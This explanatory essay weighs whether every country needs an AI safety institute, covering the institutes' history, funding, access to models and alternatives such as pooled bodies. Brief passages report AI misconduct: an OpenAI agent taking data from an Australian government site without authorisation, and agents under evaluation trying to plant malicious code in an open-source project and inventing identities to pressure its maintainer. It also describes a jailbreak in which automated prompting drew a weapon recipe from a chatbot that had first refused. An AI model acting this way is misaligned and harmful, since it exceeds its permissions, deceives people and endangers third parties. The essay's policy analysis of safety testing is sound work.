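# Should every country have its own AI safety institute, and how can national institutes share the work and the evidence?

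## What national AI safety institutes are and which countries have them

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Three years later, ten governments (counting the European Union as one) belong to an international network of such bodies, and several more have opened or promised an institute. The general term covers all of these bodies, though their official names differ. The British name includes the word "security" and the American one includes "standards", while the European Union gives the work to an office that also regulates.

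*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) identifies features that the British, American and Japanese institutes shared. All three were technical bodies inside government with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI rather than AI policy in general. None had regulatory powers, so they could find a dangerous fault in a model but could not order the developer to fix it.

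### What an institute does

Most of the work centres on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. Safeguard tests check whether a model's protections against misuse hold. In May 2026 The New York Times described one at Britain's AI Security Institute, in which four specialists asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. The chatbot refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. Other evaluations measure capability. The same institute uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, and it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish much faster. Institutes send their findings to the developer so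 that it can fix the model, and sometimes publish them.

The institutes care most about frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld one such model, Claude Mythos, from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Institutes seek pre-release access, a developer's permission to test a model before the public can use it, because faults do the least harm when testers find them early. The British institute had such access to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons. OpenAI fixed all of them before release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Nobody needs permission to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters. An institute in Nairobi can run the models that the Chinese company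 DeepSeek has published as freely as one in London can, if it has the computers.

A test result also depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best through prompts, tools and extra computation. A model may fail a hacking exercise when it can only type answers, but pass it when testers let it run programs and try again. A low score can therefore come from a weak model or from testers who elicited its abilities poorly, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

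Research is longer-term work that produces methods, papers and software. The AI Security Institute studies, among other things, how to keep control of a model that behaves somewhat differently from what its operators intend, and how chatbots influence people's views. One of its published studies found that chatbots can shift political opinions. The institute offers Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for free so that outside researchers can build on it. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects of a grant programme for outside research on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), for which it and its partners had raised £27 million.

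Standards work produces guidance for developers and other testers. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the institute's draft guidance for evaluating "uplift", which is how much a model increases a person's ability to do something, such as make a weapon. Such guidance is voluntary in the US, but Araujo and colleagues point out that technical standards in the EU feed into a regulatory process and so carry more weight.

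Advice to government is the hardest part to see from outside. Some of it is public. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter, which his office published the next day. But the institute also works with Britain's national security agencies, and The New York Times reported that it shares much of its research only with certain government bodies and companies. Counting its publications therefore understates what the British government gets from it.

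### From two institutes to a network

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce that April, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when it hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same month. Japan followed in February 2024.

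Formal cooperation began at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to work together on the science of AI safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but did not become separate members of the network, and Kenya joined without having signed it.

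The names began to change in 2025. In February, Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name. In June, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though its main role seemed "more or less the same", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. In December, after a meeting in San Diego, the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

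The American body, CAISI, changed its name again in autumn 2026, after President Trump directed federal agencies in September to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). The British institute kept its name but was transferred to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, when the government broke up its science and technology department in July 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

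Sources told Transformer for *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* in July 2026 that the American centre was still testing frontier models, as it had before it was renamed. But its stated purposes have moved away from those of Britain's AI Security Institute, the other founding institute. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the American centre: the adoption of AI across the American economy, an international environment that favours American AI, the competition with China, the secure deployment of American AI, and its protection from adversaries. The British institute gives its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

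### Which countries have one

The table covers the ten Network members and three newer bodies. Araujo and colleagues gathered the budgets for the EU, Canada and Singapore in 2024, so the figures show these bodies' starting scale and may be out of date.

| Country and institute | Year | Host body | Budget and technical staff | Legal powers | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: AI Security Institute | 2023 | Cabinet Office | about £66m a year; over 100 technical staff | none | testing frontier models; research |
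| United States: CAISSI | 2023 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | $10m a year; total staff under a third of Britain's | none | testing; voluntary standards |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | unconfirmed | none | evaluations; standards |
| European Union: AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | €46.5m at set-up; staff unconfirmed | regulates AI developers | applying the EU's AI Act; evaluations |
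| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | federal innovation department | C$50m in all; staff unconfirmed | none known | research; evaluations |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | $37m at set-up in 2022; staff unconfirmed | none known | research |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | unconfirmed | none known | evaluations; research |
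| France: INESIA | 2025 | defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | unconfirmed | none known | joining up existing testing bodies |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | 2026 | federal industry department | unconfirmed | none known | testing; advice to government |
| Kenya | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | none known | takes part in the Network |
| India: AI Safety Institute | 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, under the IT ministry | unconfirmed | none known | research through universities |
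| Germany: AI Security Institute | decision in 2026 | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | assessing models, above all for cybersecurity |
| Malaysia: AI Safety Institute | announced in 2026 | Ministry of Digital | unconfirmed | none known | testing; standards; training |

Membership in the Network is weak evidence that a country has a working laboratory. Australia was a founding member in November 2024 but did not open its institute until 2026. Kenya's membership is much better documented than any Kenyan institute. Singapore designated an existing research centre as its institute, and France linked several public bodies without creating a new one.

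There is less evidence about countries outside the Network, and lists of countries with an institute disagree. CEPA counts Germany among the countries that have established one, but The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* describes a decision to set one up, with industry pressing for a close copy of the British model. Malaysia's government announced its institute together with a national AI company, AI Malaysia Berhad, which is also meant to act as the country's "AI Security Institute". It is unclear how the two will split the work. CEPA also includes Brazil and Israel but gives no host, budget or staff for either, so their institutes are best treated as unconfirmed.

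China is harder to classify. CEPA and The New York Times say it has an institute. In 2024, however, Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in the Chinese AI Safety Network, then the body most often compared to one. A second group, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared in February 2025 and brings together existing universities and research centres. Whether the association counts as an institute depends on how important a single government-run laboratory is to the definition. China has people who could do an institute's work, but it is not a member of the international Network.

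### What the institutes cost

Published figures for the British institute's budget appear to conflict. The institute reports £66 million per financial year. Mint gives the same figure and adds that the government gave the institute £240 million in 2025. In May 2026 the New York Times reported £360 million in government backing. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised a further £120 million in October 2026, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) records that the Chancellor confirmed the sum in the Budget.

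The figures are consistent if £66 million is a yearly rate and the others are awards that cover several years. At that rate, £240 million would last a little over three and a half years. Adding the £100 million or so with which Britain started its taskforce in 2023 gives £340 million, close to the newspaper's £360 million. I infer this from the arithmetic, since Mint does not say what period the £240 million covers. Adding the £240 million to the £66 million would probably count the same money twice. The £120 million is new, but neither AFP nor Professional Security gives a timetable for it. If the Treasury spread it evenly over three years, the annual budget would rise to about £106 million.

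The American centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Britain's £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used in May, or nearly nine times as much. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, gave a slightly lower ratio of about eight to one, and Transformer wrote of "almost six times the funding". The United States is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, yet it spends far less on its institute than Britain does, and the American centre has lately lost staff and stopped publishing its research. Britain's institute also has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion.

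Congress may narrow the gap with a bill that has not yet become law. The version a House committee approved in the summer of 2026 would give the centre $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thought the centre needed closer to $100 million. By November the proposed amount was $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), and House Republicans hoped to pass the bill before the new Congress sits on 3 January 2027.

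### Who can compel access

Among the Network's members, only the EU's AI Office clearly has legal powers over the companies whose models it wants to examine. Elsewhere, institutes test unreleased models with the developer's agreement. Britain's institute has no regulatory power, and The New York Times reported that its researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models.

The American centre also gets access to models through agreements with developers. In 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release, as CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive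 it. The order expressly bars using the framework to license models or require clearance for them. A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would make such reviews compulsory, but MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to open their models to the National Security Agency, the signals intelligence service, and not to the centre.

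Even where an institute has no powers, other parts of its government may. The US Commerce Department, the centre's parent department, imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in 2026. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision.

By 2024, critics had pointed out that an institute that needs a company's goodwill to see its models may find it harder to judge them impartially. Few institutes get such access at all. In April 2026, Anthropic let only one government body outside the United States test Mythos: the British institute, the best funded in the world. A government that founds an institute today cannot assume that it will get the same access.

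Governments considering founding or enlarging an institute face two questions. The first is whether there should be an institute in every country, a few large ones, or some that several countries share. The second is what each institute should do, since none has the staff to test every leading model for every risk.

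## The case for an institute in every country

Most people who argue for a national institute want one for their own country, and few say that every country needs one. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, was asked the general question in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in June 2026. He had no confident answer but thought more institutes would probably be a good thing. Anyone who wants a general case has to build it from the arguments for particular countries.

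A government could more cheaply put a small team of experts inside an agency it already runs, such as its cybersecurity authority. Anyone arguing for a full institute therefore also has to identify something that such a team could not do.

### Who has argued for an institute, and for which country

Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), two researchers at the think tank Carnegie India, made an early case for an Indian institute in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*. They pointed out that safety was already one pillar of India's national AI programme, and argued that an institute would supply the expertise to carry it out. They expected companies to support the idea, partly because national testing capacity could counteract burdensome regulation. India founded its institute the following year.

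In Australia, hundreds of AI experts, public figures and other citizens campaigned for an institute in March 2025, and groups as different as the Business Council of Australia and Electronic Frontiers Australia backed the idea, according to the campaigners' release on EIN Presswire, *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025). The government had promised an institute at the Seoul summit and announced it in November 2025. In their joint statement, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, ministers Ayres and Charlton argued that Australia needed a hub of expertise, advice on where its laws needed updating, and public confidence in AI. Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, welcomed the decision in a statement from the UTS Human Technology Institute (2025) and expected the institute to protect Australians from harmful AI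 systems.

German advocates put more weight on national security, as Fox and Leicht (2025) did in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, written for the Kira Center, a think tank. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos in *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) and argued that the federal government lacked a detailed enough picture of what frontier models can do. Germany's National Security Council approved an institute on 8 June 2026. The institute's official purposes are to provide scientific and technical expertise and to support strategic risk assessment (Pralle, Frei et al., *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026).

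By August, OpenAI, whose models the institute might test, had also backed the plan in an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026). Industry support deserves some caution, because companies may prefer a scientific partner to a regulator. Bitkom wants the institute to have no regulatory mandate.

Malaysia's government launched its AI safety institute in July 2026 to help regulators and other organisations evaluate and manage the risks of the AI they adopt, according to GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute*. The government was still developing the institute in late November, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). The digital minister described the institute's work to parliament that month as research, testing, evaluation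 methods and safety standards.

Advocates in India and Malaysia, not only in rich countries, have made the case for a national institute. But advocates in Africa and Latin America are hard to find, even though Kenya belongs to the Network, and this leaves a gap in the argument for an institute in *every* country. A budget like Britain's £66 million a year would be a far greater burden for Kenya than for Germany, and the Kenyan government may not be persuaded by the reasons that convinced Germany's.

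### Governments listen to governments

Irving gave the clearest account of this argument, saying that "sometimes governments only listen to governments." While at the British institute, he and his colleagues would often take another government a package of research, some of it the institute's own and some from outside organisations that study frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research. He said the other government gave the package much more attention than it would have given METR and Apollo alone.

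This is probably because officials who cannot check a technical claim have to judge whoever makes it, and AI companies have a commercial interest. Leicht writes in *The Awareness Gap* that visits from the heads of AI companies made many European policymakers warier of claims about rapid progress, because they suspected a business motive. He thinks these policymakers might still listen to the most trusted parts of the US government, such as its foreign and security policy officials. An institute can also draw on information that a nonprofit cannot get. Irving said that one advantage he had in government, but not at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, was closeness to national security agencies.

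This is one insider's recollection, and Irving named no government that changed a decision as a result. The package also included the institute's own research, so its content may have mattered as much as who sent it. More importantly, he described one institute persuading *other* governments, and a few widely trusted institutes could do that for everyone.

His experience supports an institute in every country only if ministers listen most readily to their own officials, which is plausible. Leicht argues that imported experts can make policymakers aware of AI progress but cannot ensure that they act, which takes local work. But a respected adviser with a small staff in the prime minister's office could do much of that work. The case for an institute is stronger in countries that want to persuade others. A Malaysian institute with its own research might get a hearing from neighbouring governments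 that a British one would not, and a few advisers with no results of their own would have less to offer.

### Understanding other countries' results

A foreign report on a dangerous model helps only a government that can interpret it. Suppose Britain told Germany that a new model had completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network. Before warning German companies, an official in Berlin would want to know what tools the testers gave the model, whether anyone was defending the network, and whether German customers could buy the same version. People who have run such tests know to ask these questions.

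Fox and Leicht go further. They think sharing a sensitive finding with Germany makes sense only if foreign institutes are sure that someone in the German government can assess it and work out what to do about it. If they are right, partners may withhold evidence from a country because it lacks its own experts, as well as for reasons of national interest.

In-house experts can also dispute the assessments their government receives. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, suggests that the German institute could advise authorities on how to challenge assessments by AI companies or foreign institutes. Governments find other uses for these experts too. Bitkom reports that British departments now regularly ask the AI Security Institute for advice and support. Andrew Charlton said at the announcement of the Australian institute that any rules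 written that day would be out of date in six or twelve months, whereas an institute could keep learning (Ayres, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*).

But reading test results takes far fewer people than producing them. Germany itself has begun with something close to the small-team option. Its institute started as a "nucleus" that draws on staff and expertise from two existing agencies, the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency. A ministry spokesperson said in early August 2026 that the nucleus was already working, although the government had not yet chosen a permanent legal form.

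Pralle and colleagues doubt that this arrangement suits the institute's purpose. Both host agencies have enforcement powers, so a developer that shares information in confidence might fear that the Federal Network Agency would use it to seek action under the EU's AI Act. Pay is another obstacle, because German rules generally stop federally funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Pralle and colleagues favour a state-owned company exempt from those rules, as does Bitkom.

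These objections are to a particular host department and a particular pay scale. A government could meet both by putting a dozen well-paid specialists in a department that does not regulate AI. Bitkom asks for much more, at least €100 million for the first two years and €75 million a year after that, to cover competitive salaries and secure infrastructure for testing models on equal terms with their developers. A team that mainly interpreted other people's results would need little of that infrastructure. It would still need to do some research of its own, as Irving advises for any new institute, because people who never run a test are likely to get worse at recognising how tests go wrong.

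### Risks that foreign testers miss

British and American institutes have little reason to check how a model answers questions about Malaysian politics, or whether it also refuses in Malay what it refuses in English. These checks matter to Malaysia, whose digital minister said in February 2025 that the government was giving "serious consideration" to China's DeepSeek. In Free Malaysia Today's *Regulations essential for foreign AI like China’s DeepSeek, says expert* (2026), the security specialist SL Rajesh argued that AI systems carry the laws, biases and political views of the country that makes them. He worried about effects on elections, health information and social tension, and wanted Malaysia to assess the risks of a foreign platform before approving it.

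But Rajesh asked for rules and regular checks, and he did not say that a new institute should do the checking. Other bodies already have much of the local knowledge. MIMOS, Malaysia's national applied research centre, is developing deepfake detection and a tool that works with local languages to spot deviations from verified content, according to Biometric Update's *MIMOS expands digital trust and AI security efforts*. The government is also concerned that children may become emotionally dependent on chatbots, and it plans to work with the Health Ministry on the mental health side of that problem.

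On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, acting without authorisation, took information from an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Boston 25 News reported in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* that it was not clear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. A foreign institute could help explain why the agent behaved as it did, but it would be poorly placed to judge what the breach meant for Australian systems or what Parliament should change.

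The same case shows the limits of a national institute. Ayres had expected Australia's institute to be running early in 2026, months before the breach, yet the government had to wait for OpenAI's report. An existing body, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, led the review that followed. In November the government proposed to make companies report such incidents quickly and to create a regulator that could penalise them. The institute would supply technical expertise to the regulator, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). This would be useful, but a specialist team inside the regulator could do the same.

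National security is harder to delegate to outsiders. Within the EU it remains the responsibility of each member state, and Fox and Leicht point out that the European AI Office has no mandate for it. Pralle and colleagues add that the AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market, not by how exposed any one country is. A German tester with the right clearance could combine a model's scores on hacking tests with secret information about weak points in the German power grid. The German government is unlikely to give a foreign institute that information.

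A country needs a laboratory for some of this work. Testing each new model in Malay, or against copies of Australian government systems, is continuous work that takes computers and permanent staff. The laboratory can be small and can start with open-weight models such as DeepSeek's. The need for local testing is probably the best argument for institutes in many countries, but it justifies only a narrow programme of tests, not repeating what Britain already does.

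### A seat where governments set the methods

Governments that set up institutes also want a say in how the world tests AI. Ayres wanted Australia to take a lead in developing global norms. Fox and Leicht wanted Germany to join the Network and take part when influential states discussed the technology. Mohanty and Bharadwaj argued that an institute would keep India involved in such talks. They also saw a commercial benefit, since testing capacity at home could help make India's approach compatible with those of foreign markets. The Decoder reported that Germany's National Security Council included shared standards with international partners among the new institute's tasks.

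The evidence for this argument is mixed so far. Australia joined the Network well before it opened an institute, while India has an institute and is not a member. Membership appears to depend at least as much on diplomacy as on having an institute.

Membership alone doesn't give a country influence over testing methods. Government scientists who have tried a test and found its faults can argue for a better one, while a delegation without technical staff mostly has to accept what others propose. But this too may take only a few good people. A country could also seek a seat in a regional network. Malaysia is promoting a safety network for ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, with a permanent secretariat in Malaysia and programmes open to members at every stage of development, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network*.

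An institute in every country would also make each seat less valuable, because ten members can each have a real effect on a shared method but a hundred could not. The prospect of a seat is therefore a good reason for the next few countries to set up an institute, and a weaker one for the rest.

### Public trust

Australian ministers hoped that an institute would make people confident enough to use AI. Malaysia's government also wants its institute to build public trust in AI, according to MyDIGITAL's *Official launch of AI Malaysia* (2026). The reasoning is that people do not believe companies that vouch for their own products but may believe a public body that has tested them.

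The main evidence is a University of Queensland survey from November 2025. Only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and 90% said they would trust AI more if Australia had an institute working to understand its risks. The first figure suggests that company assurances are not enough. The second is weaker evidence than it appears, because respondents were judging an institute that did not yet exist, and it does not show how much more they would trust AI or whether a regulator would have reassured them equally well. The campaigners' release reports the percentages without the sample size or the full wording of the questions. Michael Noetel, who led the survey, welcomed the institute in the same release.

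An institute can also lose trust. In July 2026, AI agents that Britain's institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. Wählisch reports that the institute had given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it. Staff found and disclosed the problem themselves, which is probably the best way to keep public confidence after such a mistake. But a new, less experienced institute could make the same mistake, and the more institutes run such tests, the more likely it is that one will go wrong.

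A separate, visible institute would clearly do more for public trust than a small team inside a security agency, which most people would never hear of. But it has this advantage only if it can publish unwelcome results, and the Australian and Malaysian designs put that at some risk. Australia's institute is part of the industry department, and Malaysia's belongs to AI Malaysia, whose job includes speeding up AI adoption. If either institute finds a serious fault in a popular model, the organisation above it will have a reason to play the finding down.

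## The case for a few large institutes, shared bodies or private testers

The main argument against an institute in every country is the cost of building good tests. On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a new OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, in all 12 attempts. The median attempt cost $168. But AISI had spent five months building the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Another government with the same question about the model would save a great deal by asking Britain for the result or another run.

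### Test networks that last a few months

Many of these costs are fixed, so an institute pays them whether it tests one model or thirty. It needs specialists in hacking, biology and machine learning, enough computers to run long tests, secure premises for work on unreleased models, and realistic environments to test them in. An institute cannot get all of this with money alone. AISI built Zero Energy with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A government without a strong cybersecurity agency would have to hire that expertise or do without it.

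The spending also has to continue, because models become too capable for existing tests. Until April 2026, no model had completed either of the two simulated networks that AISI then used. That month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the 32-step corporate attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI concluded that undefended networks would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. By May, a newer version of the same model had completed both networks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, among its shorter hacking tasks, Mythos Preview also solved all six that would take a human expert eight hours or more, and did so every time. AISI could still compare the newest models only by limiting how much computation they used on each task.

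Zero Energy was the harder replacement. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so on the first attempt. A setup mistake let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, and without it Zero Energy might have gone unbeaten for longer. AISI now plans a version with stronger isolation and two separate starting points, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

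Hacking tests probably go out of date faster than most. A test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests in Malay stays useful even after models get better at breaking into networks. Those who favour more institutes can therefore reply that the cost of Zero Energy is a reason not to copy Britain's cyber programme, but a much weaker reason to avoid smaller, local tests. They can also point out that AISI already gives away Inspect, its evaluation software, and could lend a partner a finished network. But sharing a hard test widely can spoil it, because its contents may end up in the data companies use to train new models, so AISI could probably lend Zero Energy to only a few trusted partners.

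### How large an institute needs to be

The number of people a government needs for this work is uncertain, but *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) attempts an estimate. It compares nine systems for checking companies and products in high-risk industries. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical devices, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. The ninth is the EU's oversight of large online platforms.

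For each system they recorded who designed the checks, who collected the evidence and who judged it. This could be the company itself, a private auditor or a public body. They then used public data to rate each industry as low, medium or high on several conditions. Britain's National Risk Register, for example, supplied their measure of how badly an accident could hurt outsiders. Four of the conditions make an audit "critical" in their terms, where an audit is any outside check, including an evaluation:

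- The risks are uncertain, so testers have few settled standards to apply.
- A failure could seriously harm people outside the company.
- Checking the company's claims is expensive, for instance because it takes experiments and not just paperwork.
- The check involves sensitive information that could do damage if it leaked.

Public bodies did more of the work themselves where these conditions were strong and a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, public officials are heavily involved in designing the checks and in collecting and judging the evidence. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors.

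Stein and colleagues concluded that public bodies should run the AI tests that bear on national security, need access to a model's inner workings, or handle sensitive information. Private auditors could examine how a company manages its risks, do much of the security checking, and run standard benchmarks. In 2024 they were unsure how critical AI was and rated its harm to outsiders anywhere from low to high. AISI's results in 2026 make a high rating easier to defend, at least for hacking.

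To estimate staffing, they divided the number of public employees who do this kind of work in each industry by that industry's revenue, then multiplied the result by $25 billion, their figure for the American generative AI industry in 2024.

| Audited activity | Public audit staff in the US | Staff if scaled to a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
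| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | under 30 | 250–400 |
| Radio devices | under 30 | under 30 |

Stein and colleagues concluded from the more critical industries that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI. They called this a first, simplistic estimate and warned that an industry's size does not necessarily track the demand for audits. They did not measure whether any of the nine systems worked well, or show that the four conditions caused governments to do the testing themselves. The 11 experts in a separate survey also gave wide ranges. If the risks prove critical, having specialists probe one model for dangerous knowledge could take 10 to 100 people for a month.

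The table gives another reason for caution. The formula turns 40 nuclear inspectors into as many as 2,000 AI testers only because the market for nuclear cybersecurity is so small. Because it is based on revenue, it would also give a higher number every year that AI sales grew, even if the number of leading models stayed the same. "Hundreds" is best read as an order-of-magnitude guess. On that reading, Britain's institute, with 100 or more technical staff, is near the bottom of the range, and the American centre is well below it.

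The team assumes that collecting evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen testers, which is a more useful figure for a small country. At that rate, one institute with 100 specialists could cover at least eight threats. If ten countries split those specialists evenly, each institute would have ten, too few for a threat that needed the full dozen. Each institute would also need its own managers and security staff.

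Testing models also takes specialists away from other work. Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that countries other than the United States and China cannot steer how frontier models develop, and that safety advocates there should put their limited talent and money into preparing for misuse and economic disruption. He is writing about campaigners, but governments face the same trade-off. An engineer in Kuala Lumpur who tests American models could instead be protecting Malaysian hospitals from hackers.

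Supporters of more institutes have two good replies. First, if a dozen testers are enough for one threat, a small institute that picks a single threat could still be useful. Second, the study looked at systems that each serve one jurisdiction, and its four conditions do not all favour a shared body. The cost of checking is a reason to pool staff, but the sensitivity of the information is a reason to keep them in national institutes, because even a well-staffed shared institute might lack the national secrets needed to make a test realistic.

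### The burden on developers

Every institute that tests an unreleased model needs support from its developer, such as a secure connection, a version with some filters off, and engineers to answer questions. CEPA warned in 2026 that companies could face a "patchwork of overlapping evaluation regimes" if every government developed its own standards. Its writer held a Google-named policy fellowship at the think tank, and Google is one of the companies that would carry the burden. Still, if ten institutes each wanted two weeks with a model before release, testing it one after another would delay the release by 20 weeks. Testing it all at once would require the developer to support ten teams, and each extra team with access would add another way for details of the model to leak.

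Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that a finding should apply only to the version tested, and that a new version needs a fresh review. AISI's experience with Mythos Preview supports this, since a later version completed a network that the earlier one had failed to complete. Ten institutes that followed this rule would keep returning to the developer after release, once for every significant update.

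So far, the burden of overlapping tests on developers is mostly a forecast. Outside the EU, developers can generally refuse a request from a foreign institute, and Anthropic turned to only one for Mythos. Testing open-weight models requires no work from their developers. The firmest new duties come from legislators. An Illinois law will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, and a bill in Congress would require an assessment every six months. Companies would face both even if no other country opened an institute. The complaint about overlap is therefore strongest against giving many institutes the power to demand their own tests, and fairly weak against institutes that can only request them, because an overworked developer will refuse.

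When Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, European Commission vice-president Věra Jourová said that the EU's planned research structure would have to cooperate with them to prevent duplication, according to Sifted's *The UK and US are setting up national AI safety institutes* (2023).

### Regional and pooled bodies

A country unwilling to pay for its own institute could rely on a regional one. The EU AI Office serves 27 countries and, unlike most national institutes, can impose legal duties on developers. Its set-up budget of €46.5 million would be modest split among them. But Leicht doubts that the EU will enforce its rules on frontier models once they become a real burden, because a developer could quickly enlist the American government's help. He points out that the EU has already delayed enforcement of the AI Act several times. The office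 also has no mandate for national security.

A regional body saves money only if its members do not also set up their own institutes. Among the largest EU members, France has one and Germany is building one. Wählisch warns that Germany could end up with overlapping research, competing assessments and confusion over who must act on a serious threat, unless it settles how to divide the work between the new institute, other German agencies and the EU. Those who favour national institutes would answer that some overlap is worth accepting to cover security risks that the AI Office cannot. The regional option is harder to copy outside Europe. ASEAN, for example, has no equivalent of the European Commission that could make rules for developers across the region.

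Pooling could also go beyond one region. In 2023 Alexandra van Huffelen, then the Dutch minister for digitisation, was not convinced by plans for a network of national institutes. She told Sifted she favoured something more like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which companies would combine their safety work. The IPCC reviews published research and runs no laboratory, so a shared centre that tested models would be a bigger undertaking than the one she described. Member countries would pay for one set of test networks and one secure building, so each would pay much less than for a complete institute of its own.

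The weak point of a shared centre is control, because members would have to agree on where to put it, whose citizens could work on secret material, and who would see a dangerous result first. Companies would be judging their own products if they ran it, while under government control the United States and China would each have reason to withhold their most sensitive models from staff who answered to the other. A centre that copied the IPCC's pace, with several years between full assessments, would be too slow, because models can become too capable for a test within months. Supporters of national institutes can add that each member would still need people at home who understood the centre's findings.

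### Private testers under public oversight

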